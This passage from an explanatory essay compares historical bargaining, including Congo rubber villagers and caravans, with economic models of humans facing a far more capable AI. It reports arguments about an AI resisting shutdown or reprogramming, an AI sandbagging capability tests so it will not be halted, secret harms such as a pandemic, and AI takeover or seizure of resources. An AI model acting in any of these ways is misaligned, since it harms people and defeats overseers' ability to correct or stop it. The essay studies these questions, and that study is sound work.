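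Even villagers who escaped violence did not necessarily gain much from trade. In the table they get 40 if no caravan comes, so a caravan without competitors could offer them slightly more than that and keep nearly all of the gain. Leeson concedes that some caravans may have had such a monopoly, though he thinks many did not. He quotes Cameron's complaint that some villagers had so much cloth that they would sell nothing, or wanted more than he could pay. Those villagers had good alternatives to his offer because they dealt regularly with the coast. Credit kept traders from robbing a village, but the prices the village got depended on how many traders wanted its goods.

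### When withholding future output works

Producers can protect themselves this way only if the stronger party wants what they will produce later. A trader who expects a district's elephants to be gone by next year has no reason to spare its hunters. Rubber supplies ran out in one area after another, and buyers moved further inland.

A weaker party also loses leverage if the stronger one can get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. In 1913 cheaper plantation rubber from Southeast Asia caused a worldwide fall in prices that ended the African boom. Collectors could still refuse to gather wild rubber, but their refusal would matter to fewer buyers.

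Lenders also have to be able to find their debtors. The economist Dani Rodrik, replying to Leeson in Cato Unbound's *The Limits of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2007), argues that cooperation without government requires people to observe and punish each other's behaviour, and that it becomes hard to maintain in large groups whose members can move away. The villagers stayed where they were, which made them easy to rob but also safer to lend to, because lenders could find them.

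Finally, the stronger party must be unable to profit from forced labor. A passing caravan could not stand over villagers for months while they searched the forest for rubber, but the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, could keep soldiers in place. In another chapter of Heintze and von Oppen's book, Jelmer Vos describes how the state set up military posts along the Kwango, where the colony bordered Angola, claimed the wild rubber as its own and required villages to deliver fixed amounts. In 1904 it paid 0.70 francs for a kilo of bush rubber, while traders across the border paid 3.33. As in Leeson's villages, there was no rubber to seize until people collected it, but this no longer protected them because the state could force them to collect it.

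Their remaining leverage came from the border. Smugglers took an estimated 900 tons of rubber a year from the Free State's Kwango district into Angola, and some villages moved across the river. The Free State responded with patrols that seized goods and arrested porters. Rubber exports from the neighboring Angolan district fell from 500 tons in 1906 to 200 in 1907. Vos cannot say how much of that fall the Free State caused, but he thinks any part it did cause came from tighter border control, not from paying collectors a fairer price.

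## Models of humans facing a far more capable artificial agent

The Congo Free State could force villagers to gather rubber, but it still needed their labor. An artificial intelligence that was better than people at every task might not need people at all. This is the extreme case of a weak party trying to influence a strong one, and it has the least evidence because nobody has built such a system. Arguments about whether people could still influence one rest on analogies and mathematical models, and most of the models adapt existing theories of bargaining, threats and predatory rulers.

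### Trading with ants

Grace (2023) disputes the ant comparison that some people use to argue that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humanity. Humans don't trade with ants, but ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops and looking for leaks inside walls, and nobody can force them to do it.

She estimates that $5 might be enough to hire a million ants, since they eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. A colony of meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a carcass, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. Both species could gain from a deal, but people can't tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it, while an AI could tell people both.

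In the simplest deal Grace imagines, the ants leave the house and the owner doesn't kill them. Ants that accepted would be better off than poisoned ants, but might be worse off than ants that had never met a human. Being able to communicate therefore makes deals possible, but doesn't ensure that they are good for the weaker party. Grace also accepts that ants can do many things people can't, while an AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. She doubts that AI will reach that point as soon as it becomes powerful, so people may still be useful for some niche tasks for a while.

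### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at all of them. In his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026), he describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

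Suppose an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, and a human doctor can produce $200 by seeing the patient. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it as a doctor would waste computing power that could produce twice as much in engineering. Economists say that the human has a comparative advantage in medicine.

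The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of computing power does this because human brains don't run on chips, but a shortage of energy or land would limit people too. If the owners of AI could always turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but city land became too valuable to use for stables. Smith expects governments to keep people from being priced out in this way, and in 2026 he presented his argument as a reason to limit the energy and land that data centres use. He also assumes that humans own the AI, but if the AI is the stronger party, people can't count on owning it or on limiting the resources it uses.

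Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) makes a more basic objection. Comparative advantage shows that two countries can do better by trading than by each producing everything alone, but not that trading is better than conquest. Suppose the people on a piece of land can make goods worth 100 to an AI, and the AI could use the same land and sunlight to make goods worth 500. The AI would gain at most 100 by trading with them and up to 500 by removing them. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas did not necessarily stand to gain more from the inhabitants' labour than from their land.

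Humans also have less bargaining power if the agent can replace them. Yudkowsky imagines trying to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault in return for a biscuit. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from it, he won't pay that much if he can buy a biscuit more cheaply elsewhere. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law keeps the price of human labour above what a person needs to survive, so wages can be too low to live on even if nobody takes anything by force.

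### Why a predator might hold back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) grants that a future AI may be far stronger than people, care nothing about them and want as many resources as it can get. He asks whether it would then take everything. In his example, the AI wants zinc that people own and can either buy or steal it.

If people can credibly threaten to punish theft, the AI buys instead of stealing. Suppose a theft costs people 50. They have reason to punish it if punishment costs them 30, but not if it costs them 70, and the AI can work this out beforehand.

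Thompson then assumes the AI is too strong to punish. If several such AIs each dominate a territory and people can move between them, an AI that takes everything will lose people to its rivals, so it may take only part. If people can't leave, a single dominant AI is like Olson's stationary bandit, who prefers a steady tax to plunder if he is patient enough. If the AI will deal with people only once, people can keep their stocks low and sell on credit, as the central African villagers did.

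Thompson concludes that an AI becomes fully predatory only when people have no credible sanction against it, they have nowhere else to go, and it is impatient. He expects an AI to be patient, because software with backup copies has no natural lifespan. He also warns that designers who try to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals may make them more predatory. But even an AI with no natural lifespan may be impatient if it expects its developer to replace it next year, just as a ruler may be if he could soon lose his throne.

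Some outcomes that Thompson counts as avoiding the worst are still grim. By the same reasoning, he argues that an AI that enslaved people would give them food, health care and education as long as this increased what it could extract from them. The argument also requires human work to have some value to the AI. Thompson relies on comparative advantage for this, so Yudkowsky's objection about land applies to his argument too.

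### Legal rights for AIs

Thompson's AI chooses how to treat people under whatever conditions it finds, whereas Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing those conditions. They consider an AI of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with those of the company that owns it under present law. The company has good reason to switch the AI off or reprogram it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so the AI has reason to resist. Each side may then conclude that it should disable the other first.

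In an example with invented numbers, each side gets 50 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 70 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 20. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20, although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might, for example, trade a cancer treatment for computing power. No court could enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the injured side might not survive to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small bargains, and a side that destroyed the other would lose all future trade with it.

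If trade adds 40 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 90, while attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 70. Each side then does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. Attacking first is still better if it expects an attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If trade adds only 15, peace is worth 65, and each side again does better by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do.

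Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs only a right not to be switched off would work less well than giving them property rights. It would benefit AIs at people's expense, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. Property also gives an AI something to lose, so it can be fined. Schelling similarly argued that corporations gain from the right to be sued.

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who defended voting) supports the proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He argues that an AI that could legally buy paperclips would have little reason to steal them, since stealing would risk deactivation. In the discussion below his post, Steven Byrnes replied that a ruthless AI would look for ways around any rule that obstructed its goals. Owning property would help an AI make more paperclips, but it could make even more if it could also secretly start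 a profitable pandemic. The incentive to obey therefore depends on how likely the AI is to get caught, which probably falls as it becomes more capable.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. They set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". But they expect comparative advantage to keep people useful long after AIs become better at most tasks.

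### When the AI can do without people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how people's position changes as an AI stops needing them. In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy, according to what each would get without an agreement, as in Nash's bargaining theory.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | Capability: how much the AI achieves of its own goal with all the resources and full human cooperation |
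| θ | Independence: the fraction of that output it could still produce without human cooperation |
| γ | The cost people can impose on it if there is no agreement, as a fraction of the same output |
| x_h | The share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI |
| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal |

The share of resources that people need, x_h, can be small because AI may help them use resources more productively. If AI lets people produce ten times as much with the same resources, they need only a tenth of those resources to produce as much as before, so x_h is 0.1.

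Take an AI that doesn't care about people at all, so α is zero. If it leaves them a share x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x). If there is no agreement, it produces κθ and loses κγ to whatever people do to it. It accepts the agreement only if:

1 − x > θ − γ

Capability appears on both sides and cancels out, so the AI will give up at most 1 − θ + γ of the resources. People can be better off than before AI only if x_h is less than this share.

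Suppose people need at least 10% of the resources (x_h = 0.1) and can't destroy any of the AI's output. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without them, it might give up as much as 30% of the resources, which is more than they need. If it would lose only 5%, it wouldn't accept any deal that gives them 10%. If people can also destroy a tenth of its output, the most it would give up rises from 5% to 15%, so a deal that meets their needs becomes possible.

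Once the AI is fully independent, θ is 1 and only γ remains. People then keep their former standard of living only if γ is greater than x_h, which here means they can destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output. This gets harder as the AI's output grows. Sabotage that destroys 20 units removes 20% of the output of an AI that produces 100, but only 2% if it produces 1,000.

If people rely on γ alone, they are in the position of the gang that threatened the shopkeeper. The AI pays them not to do damage and would prefer they didn't exist, so it has reason to disarm them, as the richer side often did in the contest models.

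People may not get a deal they could live with, even when the AI would accept one. On one path that Mohseni computes, people need a third of the resources, and the AI would accept a deal that gives them this share until it could produce two thirds of its output without them. But he assumes that the AI's bargaining power grows along the way, and people fall below their old standard of living when it can produce only about a third of its output alone. He chose this path to illustrate the model, so the numbers are not a forecast.

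Because leverage depends on θ, Mohseni recommends monitoring both how capable AI systems are and how much of the labour, chips and power they need still requires people.

### Where Thompson and Mohseni differ

Thompson's conclusion sounds much more hopeful than Mohseni's, but the two models mostly answer different questions.

The models differ mainly in how much the AI depends on people. In Thompson's model, an AI that takes everything this year gets less in later years, because people stop producing. So a patient AI, like the stationary bandit, would rather collect a tax of 40 every year than seize 100 now and 10 a year afterwards.

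If the AI has machines that can work the mines after the seizure and bring it 60 a year, seizure pays more than the tax in every year, so people aren't protected however patient the AI is. A more patient AI in fact gains more by seizing: 240 in today's terms if it values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, and 2,040 if it values it at 0.99. Thompson's argument therefore applies to an AI that still needs human producers, and Mohseni's most pessimistic results apply to one that doesn't.

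Thompson also treats the AI's patience as a restraint on it, while Mohseni includes patience in the AI's bargaining power, where it hurts people, as in Rubinstein's model. Both can be true of the same AI, since its patience may keep it from plundering people and still leave them with a poor deal.

Finally, Thompson and Mohseni have different standards of welfare. Suppose an AI takes 40% of everything people produce, forever, and gives them nothing in return. Thompson would say that people have avoided the worst outcome. By Mohseni's standard, people have lost, because they would be better off if the AI did not exist.

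Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He expects it to have little reason to steal, and suggests that people could bribe it to reduce harmful side effects such as pollution. But a bribe has to be something the AI wants and can't more easily make or take for itself, and it isn't clear what people could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

### Only irreplaceable suppliers keep leverage

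Most people may have no leverage over AI even while it depends on human work. Suppose an AI needs a part that either of two regions can make. Each region had an income of 100 before AI and would have 60 without the AI's order, because AI has taken over some of its land and energy. If one region asks for 90, the other can ask for 80 and win the order. They undercut each other until the winner accepts 60.

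This happens no matter how badly the AI needs the part, because either region can supply it. This is the same result as for the interchangeable suppliers earlier, and forming a bloc could help here too.

Competition between AIs doesn't solve the problem either. If several AIs bid for the help of humanity as a whole, they can drive humanity's share up to 1 − θ, the full value of its cooperation, but the highest bid falls to zero when that value does.

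Mohseni also computes an example in which 5% of the population controls something the AI can't do without, such as the supply of chips. This group stays above its old standard of living until θ reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5. The groups differ because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If the majority matched the small group on both, it would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. Government control of chips might therefore preserve human leverage over AI, but whether most people benefit would depend on how those in control treat them.

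### How much the AI would have to care

People without leverage can still do well if the AI gives some weight to their welfare. Mohseni's model shows how large that weight has to be. He measures human welfare on a scale on which people had about 0.63 before AI and would have zero with no resources. For a fully independent AI, leaving people the share x_h means giving up κx_h of its own output to provide 0.63 of human welfare. It prefers this to leaving them nothing only if:

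α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κx_h

Rearranging gives the least alignment that could be enough:

α = κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

With x_h at 0.1, α has to be at least 0.61 when capability is 10 and at least 0.94 when capability is 100. The last column of the table gives the requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power. The AI then in effect chooses the human share itself, so it must care enough to keep giving until people have the full tenth.

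| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The requirement rises because a more capable AI loses more of what it wants by giving up the same share of resources. The exact figures depend on the units Mohseni uses for the two payoffs, so an alignment of 0.94 doesn't correspond to any score a developer could look up. The upward trend is more meaningful, but it depends on x_h staying the same. If an AI with a capability of 100 made resources a hundred times as productive for people, they would need only 1% of them, and the minimum would still be 0.61. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

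Competition can also reduce how much AIs care for people. Suppose aligned AIs leave people a tenth of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs spread in proportion to what they keep. The misaligned ones then take over unless punishment takes more than a tenth of their resources on average. Inspectors who catch 40% of them and confiscate half their resources impose an average loss of 20%, which is enough. But if the inspectors are themselves AIs, and only aligned ones do the job honestly, they catch fewer offenders as misalignment spreads. In this example, misaligned AIs take over if they start as more than half of the population and die out if they start as less. As with committed minorities, a small difference in numbers near the threshold can decide the outcome.

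### Being left alone

An AI that no longer needs people might also have less reason to harm them. Barnett argues that as people become less important to the economy, they become easier to eliminate but also less of an obstacle. Most people today have no reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who don't stand in their way, but might have one if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments.

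This safety is like that of a poor and remote village, and it lasts only while the AI doesn't want what people have. Mohseni agrees that people keep their former standard of living if the AI can get everything it wants without touching their resources. But an AI can harm people without attacking them, for example by outbidding them for energy and land. Barnett anticipates a version of this objection, that humans often kill wild animals by clearing forests for other purposes, but he doubts AIs would treat people the same way.

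He also thinks that even if AIs extorted money from people, people would be better off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. Byrnes is less optimistic. He expects the terms to get worse as people become less able to resist, until the AIs offer them a painless death in return for not fighting. Both sides might still prefer that to a war, so an agreement guarantees little to a side that would fare terribly without one.

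Much depends on whether the AI's goals can be satisfied. An AI that wanted a fixed number of paperclips might stop when it had them, and would then lose little by leaving people alone. Mohseni tested this by solving his model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. When the value the AI placed on resources grew with its capability, 42% of the combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999. When it didn't grow, none required as much as 0.9. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show how much of his pessimism comes from assuming unlimited goals.

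Yudkowsky thinks that easily satisfied AIs are unlikely to last. A company that built an AI content with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another AI. Companies earn more from systems that persist with hard problems, and even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it. He also doesn't think it matters that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but an AI collecting all the rest would still gain slightly by taking Earth's portion. His argument gives reasons to expect at least one AI with large ambitions, but it doesn't show that every AI would have them or that the others would let an ambitious one take everything.

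Satisfying an AI's goals would also not protect everything that people value. If people want the power to correct the AI as well as a comfortable life, the AI has to accept the risk that they will change its goal. In Mohseni's model, even an AI with a small appetite must be somewhat aligned to accept this risk, and the more effective the power of correction, the more aligned the AI must be.

### Acting before the leverage is gone

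An AI that needs people today may promise to treat them well once it no longer needs them. Like any party that is growing stronger, it has trouble making that promise believable. People who foresee this may prefer to halt the development of more capable AI, even if both sides could do better under a promise the AI was certain to keep.

Making an AI somewhat more aligned doesn't necessarily stop people from halting its development wastefully, meaning that both sides lose by the halt. In one example, Mohseni considers many possible future levels of independence and bargaining power. People halt development wastefully in 65% of these cases if the AI doesn't care about them, and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8. The rate is higher because the more caring AI gives people such a good deal that they have more to lose by continuing. The wasteful halts disappear only when alignment passes about 0.995.

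To halt at the right moment, people also need to know how capable the AI has become. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding its ability takes little effort and usually works, even an AI that cares about them has reason to do badly on their tests, because it expects to do more good if they let it continue. People could then learn little about its ability from poor results, and nothing about its intentions from catching it hiding that ability.
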